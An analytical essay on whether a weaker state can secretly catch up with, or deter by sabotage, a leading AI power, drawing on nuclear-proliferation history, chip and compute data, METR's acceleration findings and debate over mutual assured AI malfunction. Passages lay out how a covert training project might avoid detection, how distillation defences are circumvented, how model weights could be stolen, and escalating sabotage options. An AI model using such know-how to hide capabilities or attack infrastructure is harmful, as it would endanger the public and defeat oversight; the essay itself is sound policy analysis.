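China is the leading example of a weaker state that avoided confrontation while it grew. In 1989, Western governments imposed sanctions on China over the Tiananmen Square killings, and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, advised his colleagues to stay calm, avoid claiming leadership and follow a policy of *taoguang yanghui*. Americans usually translate this as "hiding capabilities and biding time". Many Chinese diplomats and scholars say it just means keeping a low profile.

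Deng's remarks can support either translation. In 1992 he said that if China kept a low profile for some more years, it would become a greater political force and its voice would carry more weight abroad. He clearly expected China to benefit from waiting, but he didn't say that it should eventually displace the United States.

The policy ended gradually. In 2009, after the financial crisis had hurt the United States more than China, President Hu Jintao kept the phrase but told diplomats to be more active. In 2013 his successor, Xi Jinping, began calling for China to "strive for achievement".

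In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi argues that China's low-profile policy was part of a plan to displace the United States, first in Asia and later worldwide. He cites China's actions at the time and Communist Party texts that, in his reading, linked the policy to China's relative weakness. By his account, China quietly weakened America's ability to put pressure on it between 1989 and 2008. Its navy invested in submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships away, rather than in aircraft carriers. China also joined regional organisations, partly to stop Washington from using them against it. After 2008 it began building its own influence in Asia more openly.

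David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan reach a very different conclusion in *What Does China Want?* (2025). They analysed 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and they argue that the government's aims are limited and long-standing and mostly concern its own stability and territorial claims. Public statements are weak evidence about a state that might be hiding its ambitions. But much of Doshi's evidence about China's behaviour is ambiguous too, since a government would buy submarines to keep the American navy away whether it wanted to dominate Asia or only to feel safe.

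Whatever China intended, it gained a great deal by waiting. At market exchange rates, its economy was about 6 per cent the size of America's in 1990 and about three quarters in 2021. Everyone who traded with China could see this growth, though other governments couldn't see how it would use its new strength. China mostly waited openly, so its success is weak evidence about whether a state could hide a dangerous new weapon for thirty years.

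China was also lucky in its rival. American companies profited from Chinese growth, many American politicians expected trade to make China more liberal, and after 2001 the US government was preoccupied with terrorism and the Middle East.

Other weaker parties have had much less time. When European traders brought muskets to New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, the Maori tribes near where the traders landed got them first. Some of these tribes then tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that these attacks were partly preventive, because the rival tribes would soon have had muskets too. The tribes without muskets were in danger because they were temporarily weak and likely to catch up, not because they had provoked anyone by hiding weapons.

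### Iran at the threshold

Iran has tried several of these strategies. It pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme from the late 1980s until the programme was exposed in the early 2000s. It then hedged, keeping the ability to enrich uranium without building a bomb. In 2015 it accepted strict limits in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States abandoned that agreement in 2018. By mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

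Iran was in a dangerous position because it was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but didn't have one to deter them. Israel attacked its nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of the main nuclear sites nine days later. By Volpe's reasoning, Iran had passed the point where its capability was most useful for bargaining. Israel's attack also fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings, since Israel and Iran had begun striking each other directly in 2024. Iran then restricted international inspections, so other governments knew less about its remaining uranium than before.

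During the 2026 conflict with the United States and Israel, Iran reportedly threatened energy facilities in the Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a large share of the world's oil. The political scientist Daniel Sobelman calls this approach triangular coercion, in which a weaker side that can't hurt its main enemy enough threatens a third party whose safety or trade the enemy values. Lieberman reports in *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion* that some observers credited the strategy with limiting escalation and helping Iran to keep resisting.

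Lieberman also points out that the main weakness of Iran's threat is that it works only if the stronger side would rather hold back than let its partners suffer. If Washington decided that a decisive victory was worth the damage to the Gulf states, Iran would lose most of this leverage. The threat also didn't prevent the conflict from starting.

Farago describes both North Korea and Iran as mainly concerned with self-preservation when they turned to nuclear weapons. But North Korea had China's protection, and its artillery could hit Seoul, the capital of an American ally. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Iran had no comparable protector, and for years its leaders stopped short of deciding to build a weapon.

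### What the records leave out

All these figures suffer from selection bias, which arises when the cases researchers can observe differ from those they can't. Suppose 100 weak states face a stronger enemy. Sixty have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war and the other forty have a 40 per cent chance. If the first sixty give in and the rest fight, historians will record that weak states win 40 per cent of their wars, although the average chance for the whole group was 22 per cent. A government with poor prospects would be mistaken to take encouragement from Arreguín-Toft's 30 per cent.

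Sechser's data have a similar problem. A superpower often gets what it wants without threatening anyone, because its neighbours can guess what would happen if they refused. It may need to explicitly threaten mainly the most stubborn ones. A weaker challenger may make threats only when it has good reason to expect success. Downes and Glaser (2026) criticise both sides of the debate over nuclear threats for not taking enough account of such choices in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. Strength may therefore be more useful than Sechser's percentages suggest.

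Successful deterrence is hard to count because it leaves no war to study. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data cover more than actual attacks, but they would still miss a government that considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and never wrote it down. In *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang told MIT that other researchers had neglected hedging because they concentrated on states that got the bomb. His own study includes hedgers but, as Shaw notes, leaves out the many states that never seriously considered nuclear weapons.

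Successful concealment is the hardest outcome to count. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. If it had kept quiet, researchers might still be arguing over whether any state had ever succeeded by hiding. A state that began a small secret programme and gave it up before anyone noticed wouldn't appear in the data. Still, Narang's low success rate for hiding is probably roughly right for nuclear weapons, because they take large facilities to build and a state that wants to deter its enemies eventually has to let them suspect that it has some.

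### From guerrillas and bombs to AI

Guerrilla war offers an AI follower few practical lessons. Guerrillas survive by scattering among people who support them, but training a leading AI model takes a great many chips and a lot of electricity, usually at a few sites. An occupying army may tire of a long war, whereas an AI leader that is still improving its models may become stronger the longer the contest lasts. If the leader's government believes that losing the AI race would threaten national survival, the follower also can't count on being more determined.

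Sechser's argument applies more directly. A follower that agreed to stop developing AI would lose some of its ability to resist the next demand, so it would have more reason to refuse than a state asked to give up a remote province.

The nuclear cases differ from AI because a nuclear latecomer can protect itself without catching up with the leader. Narang treats a state's pursuit of nuclear weapons as complete once it has its first bomb, because other states can then no longer realistically prevent it from going nuclear. North Korea doesn't need as many bombs as the United States to deter an invasion. No known level of AI capability would give a follower similar protection. A follower might spend three years secretly matching the leader's current system, only to find that the leader's newer ones can defeat it.

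Sabotage may also have to come earlier against an AI project than against a nuclear one. Bombing a reactor stops it from producing more plutonium, but a state can copy a finished AI model and keep it in many places. An attacker that waited until training was over would have to find every copy or destroy enough computers to keep the follower from using the model on a large scale. A follower that hides its project therefore has some hope of safety once training is over, which gives its rival a stronger reason to strike before then.

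Nearly every rich country also has commercial reasons to build data centres and train engineers, so many could reach something like Iran's threshold without deciding to seek a weapon. This makes an innocent explanation easier to believe but a promise to stop harder to verify. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a state has enriched and to what level, but governments have no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to being a decisive weapon.

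Sheltering under a stronger state's protection has the best record among vulnerable nuclear states, but such shelter may be harder to find in AI. The United States could tolerate Pakistan's bomb because the bomb didn't threaten America's position as a superpower. A protector that hoped to dominate through AI would have less reason to let a client build a rival system. If it only rented out access to its own models, it could withdraw that access at any time.

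## Could an AI follower catch up unnoticed?

China probably couldn't build enough computing capacity to overtake the United States without anyone noticing. It would have a better chance of hiding a new algorithm, a stolen model or the abilities of a system it hasn't released. How much these would help depends on how far behind China is, which outsiders can measure only roughly.

### The gap in late 2026

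When analysts say that China is seven months behind, they mean that its best models perform about as well as the best American ones did seven months ago. By Epoch AI's measure, the lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. For a while it seemed to be shrinking. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and The Decoder reports that a British government institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

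In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley. Within days, British and American government testers reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was much worse at hacking than the newest frontier systems. By late November the gap looked wider again, partly because a widely used index had new tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index, compared with 65 for the best American one, and that the lag might reach nine months.

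These comparisons cover only released models. American labs often hold back their most capable systems for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though that is one writer's estimate. Here the leader, not the follower, is hiding its strength, so a follower that plans around a seven-month gap may be further behind than it thinks.

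The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip.

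China's own chips won't close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Memory is the main shortage now, but as China makes more of it, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory by 2028, up from nearly three times in 2026.

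### What a rival can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI studied the Horinger data centre site from satellite images. Epoch's analysts counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much electricity the site could use. The cooling buildings could handle 286 megawatts, which the analysts checked against the electrical substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). They estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. An intelligence agency could presumably do better. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a dangerous new system or answering customers' questions.

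Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range wider than the whole capacity of Colossus 2. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even the low estimate would be enough for a secret project if someone could gather the chips in one place. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts. A site a tenth that size would be much harder to pick out among ordinary data centres.

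A follower could also split training between several small sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers might notice the unusual traffic between the sites, though a competent state might disguise it. Recruitment could expose a secret project too, because few researchers can push the frontier forward, and colleagues would probably notice if the best of them disappeared into a government programme.

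Better algorithms make hiding easier. Estimates in Barnett's paper suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 next year at the slow end, and fewer than 2,000 at the fast end. But the leader's best model would also have improved by then. A small hidden project is therefore more likely to match an older leading model than to pass the current one, unless it finds something the leader doesn't know.

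That possibility is central to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which criticises MAIM, the proposal that rivals should sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Sabotage can deter such a bid only if rivals can see it coming. The essay gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because new algorithms or better use of data may matter as much.
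- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can recognise it and governments can respond.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites.
- Spying on a rival's progress also makes it possible to steal its secrets, so the rival may treat monitoring as an attack.

A government could therefore miss a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, or wrongly infer one when the rival is only stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

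The essay's main example of a surprise is the model R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies did. Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they hadn't expected it. R1 shows that a follower can get closer to the frontier than its rival thinks. It is weaker evidence that a follower could secretly take the lead, since almost two years later Chinese models were still about six months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

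AI Frontiers also argues that China can watch American labs more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because security at American labs is lax and China's government faces fewer limits on domestic counterintelligence. That may help China judge its own position, but it doesn't make China safer if American officials assume the worst about what they don't know.

### How long could a secret project last?

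There is no accepted estimate of how soon a rival would discover a covert AI project. The answer depends on the chance of discovery each month and on how many months the project takes. If the monthly chance stays the same, the total chance grows like this:

| Chance of discovery each month | Over 4 months | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 22% | 38% |
| 5% | 19% | 46% | 71% |
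| 10% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
| 20% | 59% | 93% | over 99% |

In the main example from Debs and Monteiro's model, the weaker side stops gaining from secret arming once the chance of detection reaches about 72 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each month, the cumulative chance reaches that level in about a year. At 2 per cent a month, it takes more than five years.

A follower that is short of chips is near the bottom right of the table because it has to build power lines, cooling plants and large halls, which takes a long time and can be seen from space. A follower with a much better algorithm is near the top left because it might need only a few months on computers it already has. But it can't plan such a discovery the way it can plan a data centre.

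China might also catch up by concentrating the chips it already has. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that the relevant measure is the computing power in a single project, and that both countries divide theirs among many companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. A quarter of that would match Colossus 2. But about a million are in foreign data centres that China only rents, and taking chips from Alibaba or Tencent would disrupt services that millions of people use, which rivals would probably notice.

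AI fits the model badly in one respect. A rival may be almost certain to find a large data centre but have little chance of proving what it is for. Building in the open therefore isn't enough to give a follower the safety that the model predicts for a state whose rival can see everything. The follower would also have to show what it is doing with the chips.

### Ways to catch up

The cheapest way to catch up is to imitate the leader. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. According to Institute for Progress figures reported by ChinaTalk, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead. Followers also save money by waiting, since they can buy training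 data months later at a lower price and skip methods the leader has found useless.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of making about 16 million exchanges with its models to distill them, and in September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and the Chinese government rejects such accusations. If the accusations are accurate, distillation is a poor way to catch up unnoticed, because the copying takes place on the leader's own servers, where the leader can notice it.

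The leader can also make imitation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But resellers still offer access through foreign accounts, and a model working as a programmer has to show its code and the commands it runs. Chinese labs can test that code and learn from it without seeing the reasoning. Imitation should therefore remain useful in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. A follower can stay close behind a leader by copying it, but can't overtake it that way.

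Another shortcut is to start from open weights, the files of a trained model that a developer lets anyone download. For most countries this is the easiest way to get a strong model. Chinese labs are more often the publishers, which limits how much they can hide, because outsiders can test a model as soon as it appears. A Chinese lab that stopped publishing would gain some secrecy, but it would lose foreign users and give the US government reason to ask why it had stopped.

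Stealing a model would be faster. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A model trained on 100,000 chips can run on only a few, so the thief could hide it almost anywhere. But a few chips can run only a few copies, and the follower would again need large data centres to run thousands of copies for research or cyberattacks.

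All these methods work better with more chips, and American export controls limit China's supply. American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, although the US government has considered applications for some models, including Nvidia's H200, since January 2026. It has tightened the rules for Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

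Some banned chips get past American export controls. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on such chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The controls also encourage China to replace American technology, and DeepSeek has begun adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Still, China would gain a great deal if the controls were looser. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that sales of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

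China's reliance on American-designed chips gives it a reason to avoid confrontation that has little to do with the risk of war. The Institute for Progress expects these chips to provide about 65 per cent of China's computing power in 2027. As long as China relies on them, openly challenging Washington could cut off much of the supply that makes waiting worthwhile.

### Is waiting becoming more costly?

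A follower's odds of catching up could fall quickly while it waits if the leader's AI has begun to speed up the leader's research. The best public evidence on whether this is happening comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff for 11 weeks before reporting on 5 November 2026.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed, with a lot of uncertainty, about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR's evidence included three unreleased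 models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier figure, which left out the newest models, was 1.7 times.

Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and the follower continues at the old one. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from seven months of progress to 19. The usual measure, the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, would be only nine and a half months. For the first seven months it wouldn't change at all, even though the follower was losing ground.

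Imitation would only partly help. Even if the follower copied the leader well enough to stay exactly seven months behind, the gap in capability would double, because those seven months would contain as much progress as 14 months did at the old rate. Whether this matters depends on the contest. A company selling chatbots may do fine with a model that is seven months old, but a government may not be able to defend its networks with one against the leader's newest hacking system.

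METR's result may apply less well to the whole race. It covers one company and tasks that are easy to check, and METR noted that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Removing the evidence makes the finding harder to check and the methods harder for a follower to copy.

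Followers can use AI in their research too. Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants, and a Chinese lab could do the same with slightly worse models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese company MiniMax already says one of its models helped train itself. But running many AI assistants, and the experiments they propose, takes many chips. With a sixteenth of the computing power, Chinese labs will probably gain less from automated research than their rivals. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. If it is right, a follower waiting for the leader to slow down may wait too long.

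### How might the leader react?

RAND has tested how Americans might respond to news of a Chinese bid for AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the president through a simulated National Security Council process. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked the government for support.

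The participants wanted to know whether the claims were true, and worried that the government couldn't judge them. They often recommended investing more in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and some options would have given American labs access to classified data. Participants who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those most worried about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

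These exercises suggest that a leader might respond by speeding up, a possibility that Debs and Monteiro's model leaves out. A follower whose secret project was discovered might not lose its data centres, but it could provoke a richer rival into spending far more on the race. Because the computing gap is so large, that spending could cancel all the project's gains.

Six role-playing exercises can't predict what a president would do. The participants also had an easier problem than a real government might face, because they learned of the Chinese programme at the start, when it was only a plan, and soon heard that an American company was ahead. A government that discovered a nearly finished Chinese system, with no American equivalent, would have less time and more reason to consider sabotage.

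American officials may also see a threat where there is little evidence of one. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington suspect China of having a secret advantage, although tests have consistently shown it to be behind. She thinks they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. An announcement of a $200 billion programme would encourage that mistake.

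If Qian is right, a follower already faces too much suspicion for hiding or stalling to work. China might be safer letting outsiders test its best models, as they did with Kimi K3, than keeping Washington uncertain about what they can do. Even then, Washington would want to know what Chinese labs hadn't released.

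## Can threats of sabotage deter a stronger AI power?

A follower that can't catch up might try to stop the leader from pulling away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival dominance. MAIM is the main argument for confronting a stronger rival early instead of waiting. Early confrontation makes most sense for a state that is fairly sure it is about to lose everything and could survive the leader's retaliation. No government is clearly in that position yet.

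### Why act before losing?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the system, which might then be a danger itself. A government that believed this would have no reason to wait and see how the project turned out.

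Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the dangerous stage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems, rather than assisting people as they do today. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. The follower's threats might then be worthless, and it couldn't rely on the leader's promises either. They point out that Russia would take little comfort from American assurances of peaceful intentions.

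They also think sabotage would work today. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres, a fragile chip supply chain, and companies with lax security. Protecting all of these would take time and effort that a developer would rather spend on getting ahead.

A saboteur would start with covert interference. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for starting small. The leader gets several chances to back down, and the saboteur may find that mild measures are enough.

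Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make this process more predictable. Rivals would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, explain how they would escalate, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look aggressive. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that countries wanting MAIM to work should build data centres far from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

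So the leader would have to leave itself open to attack on purpose. But Mueller notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a state trying to deter attacks might instead put likely targets near civilians, so that an attacker would expect a fiercer response.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Each side could build new missiles without provoking a strike, because the threat applied only to their use. Under MAIM, a state would attack to stop its rival from acquiring a capability, even if the rival had no plans to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the usual term is prevention, because the rival need not be about to attack.

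Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The nuclear peace lasted because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep order.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible violations, reliable attribution of attacks, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, whether the response would succeed, and whether states would keep control of the technology.

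Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these tests apply to retaliation. A saboteur responds to a dangerous project rather than an attack, so it doesn't need to identify an attacker or keep weapons in reserve for a second strike. This answers part of the criticism, but a saboteur still has to recognise a dangerous project and do it serious damage.

Attribution also matters when sabotage is meant as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, mild attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival won't get that message if it mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault, and Fearon notes that the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to tell the difference. The follower therefore has to let the leader know who was responsible, and then face the leader's response.

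### Where would the red line be?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation on its own. The extreme case would be easy to recognize, but a leader could approach it through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. At Anthropic, for example, AI has sped up research considerably but still works mainly as an assistant to the researchers. It is hard to say how much of the remaining human work AI would have to take over before a rival could call the research autonomous.

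Abecassis adds that this line comes very late, because a model that can write ordinary software by itself is already close to one that can do AI research. Rivals would therefore have little warning. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. A foreign government relying on spies would know even less.

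Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't always need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a red line as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

The grid example works because a state can easily stay far from the line by not attacking the grid. But an AI company has to improve its models every few months to stay in business, so it can't keep a safe distance from a forbidden level of capability unless it knows roughly where that level is.

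Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But a follower would then be threatening violence over what is now normal business, and it could hardly demand such a limit without accepting it too.

### Would the follower find out in time?

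A follower can find the leader's large data centres but can't easily see what they are being used for, so it would need good spies or permission to inspect them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it can't yet see. The state could instead threaten other targets until its rival allowed inspections, but governments have good reason to resist that sort of blackmail.

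The follower also needs time to act. Abecassis notes that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Suppose the follower needs four months to confirm that a recursion has begun and two more to give warnings and try mild sabotage. If the leader needs a year to gain a decisive advantage, the follower has six months left for stronger measures. If the leader needs only three months, it will have that advantage a month before the follower confirms the recursion.

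Very slow progress would also undermine MAIM, Delaney points out, because a follower could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects something like this. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than others, and that its discoveries will take years to turn into products and weapons.

If he is right, a follower could wait for a clearer sign of danger than a training run, such as the mass production of a new weapon. By then, though, sabotaging AI research might no longer be enough.

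### How long would the damage last?

Sabotage that only delays the leader can still help. In the earlier example, the follower is seven months behind when the leader doubles its pace. Without sabotage, the gap grows to 19 months of progress after a year. If sabotage stops the leader for the first six months of that year, the gap at the end is only seven months. But it then grows by a month every month, so the follower would have to sabotage the leader again to keep the gap from widening, and the leader would be expecting it.

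If the leader retaliated and both sides stopped for six months, the gap after a year would be 13. A follower that cared only about the gap might therefore prefer mutual sabotage to peace. Sabotage would appeal to it less if it made much of its progress by copying the leader's models, since it would be disabling the source of its own improvements.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a rival's AI development. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have. In two series of war games he describes, China and the United States often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both slowed down, but he has yet to see a game in which attacks, even open ones, halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited.

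Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, argued in an earlier commentary that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might not need to hit them all, because developers train their largest models at a few sites. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader could rebuild those sites, move the work elsewhere or spread it across more sites.

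Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defences against sabotage would take a long time and slow the leader down. They are probably right that, for the next few years, a determined major power could seriously delay the leader. If a follower is going to act at all, it therefore has a reason to act sooner, since each year of warning lets the leader protect itself better.

### Would the leader stop?

Even a believable threat can fail to deter. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state gains little by giving in to MAIM, because halting its AI programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope the programme survives.

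Whether a threat of sabotage can deter a stronger AI power depends on what the threat forbids. Suppose the leader's ordinary AI business is worth 10 to it, and a successful bid for dominance through recursive self-improvement would be worth 100 in total. If the follower demands an end to all advanced AI, complying would forfeit the 10 as well, so the leader has nothing to lose by continuing. If the follower objects only to recursive self-improvement, the leader can comply and keep the 10. The threat of sabotage that would also destroy the ordinary business should then deter the leader, but only if the bid has less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding despite the sabotage.

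So a narrow threat is better than a broad one, but the sabotage must be very reliable. Abecassis thinks it won't be. He argues that the prospect of a delay won't deter the stronger power when the prize is world domination, so the follower would have to threaten wider punishment, with a greater risk of war. But he allows that cautious leaders might give up a project that would probably fail, even if the potential prize made it a good bet on average.

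Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a leader that refused to stop. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking its rivals. They add that if it fortified its data centres and rejected all talks, other states would know it was hostile. This inference is weak, because a leader with no hostile plans would also want protection if its rivals kept threatening to attack it.

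The threat of sabotage might also speed up the race. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block their attack. A leading state that expected sabotage would therefore have a reason to finish sooner and to hide how close it was.

### Is the threat worth carrying out?

The leader can threaten the saboteur in return. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines can work. If such a threat does deter attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres.

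Suppose keeping a balance of power is worth 100 to the follower, domination by the leader is worth 0, and a major war is worth −400. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of domination enough to justify the risk of war.

| Chance of domination without sabotage | Highest acceptable risk of war if sabotage halves that chance | Highest acceptable risk of war if sabotage cuts it by a tenth |
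|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A government that doubts superintelligence will let anyone dominate should accept almost no risk of war to stop its development, while one that thinks domination is likely might accept a considerable risk. The newsletter Import AI describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI could become might make leaders more willing to attack, but the alternative is to leave them uninformed.

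A weaker side might look for sabotage too minor to provoke a war. Mueller thinks there is certainly some level below which an attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody knows exactly where it is. But he adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage, so sabotage with a low risk of war could also achieve little.

Nuclear weapons improve the follower's position. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. A follower that believed its survival was at stake might accept more risk than a leader that could live comfortably without dominance.

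But Fearon also expects nuclear deterrence to survive superintelligence, which would leave a nuclear-armed follower with little reason to attack early. States without nuclear weapons have more to fear from a superintelligent rival, but their threats of sabotage are less credible because they have less protection against retaliation.

### From sabotage to war

Even a limited attack on an AI project could start a larger conflict. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure also serves the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might mistake a limited attack for a much bigger one. The saboteur could also act on bad intelligence and strike a project that was no threat. Rehman and his colleagues warn that rivals would watch each other nervously, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

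Starting with mild sabotage reduces this danger only if mild sabotage often works. Suppose the follower is willing to escalate through four stages, with risks of major war of 1, 3, 10 and 30 per cent. If each stage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the leader, the total risk of war is about 8 per cent, because the follower usually succeeds before the last stage. If each has only a 20 per cent chance, the total risk is about 23 per cent. With the values behind the table, a 23 per cent risk would be too high even for a follower that was certain that the leader would otherwise dominate it and that sabotage would eventually prevent this.

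Such a follower might do better to stop after the second stage, but then the leader could simply hold out.

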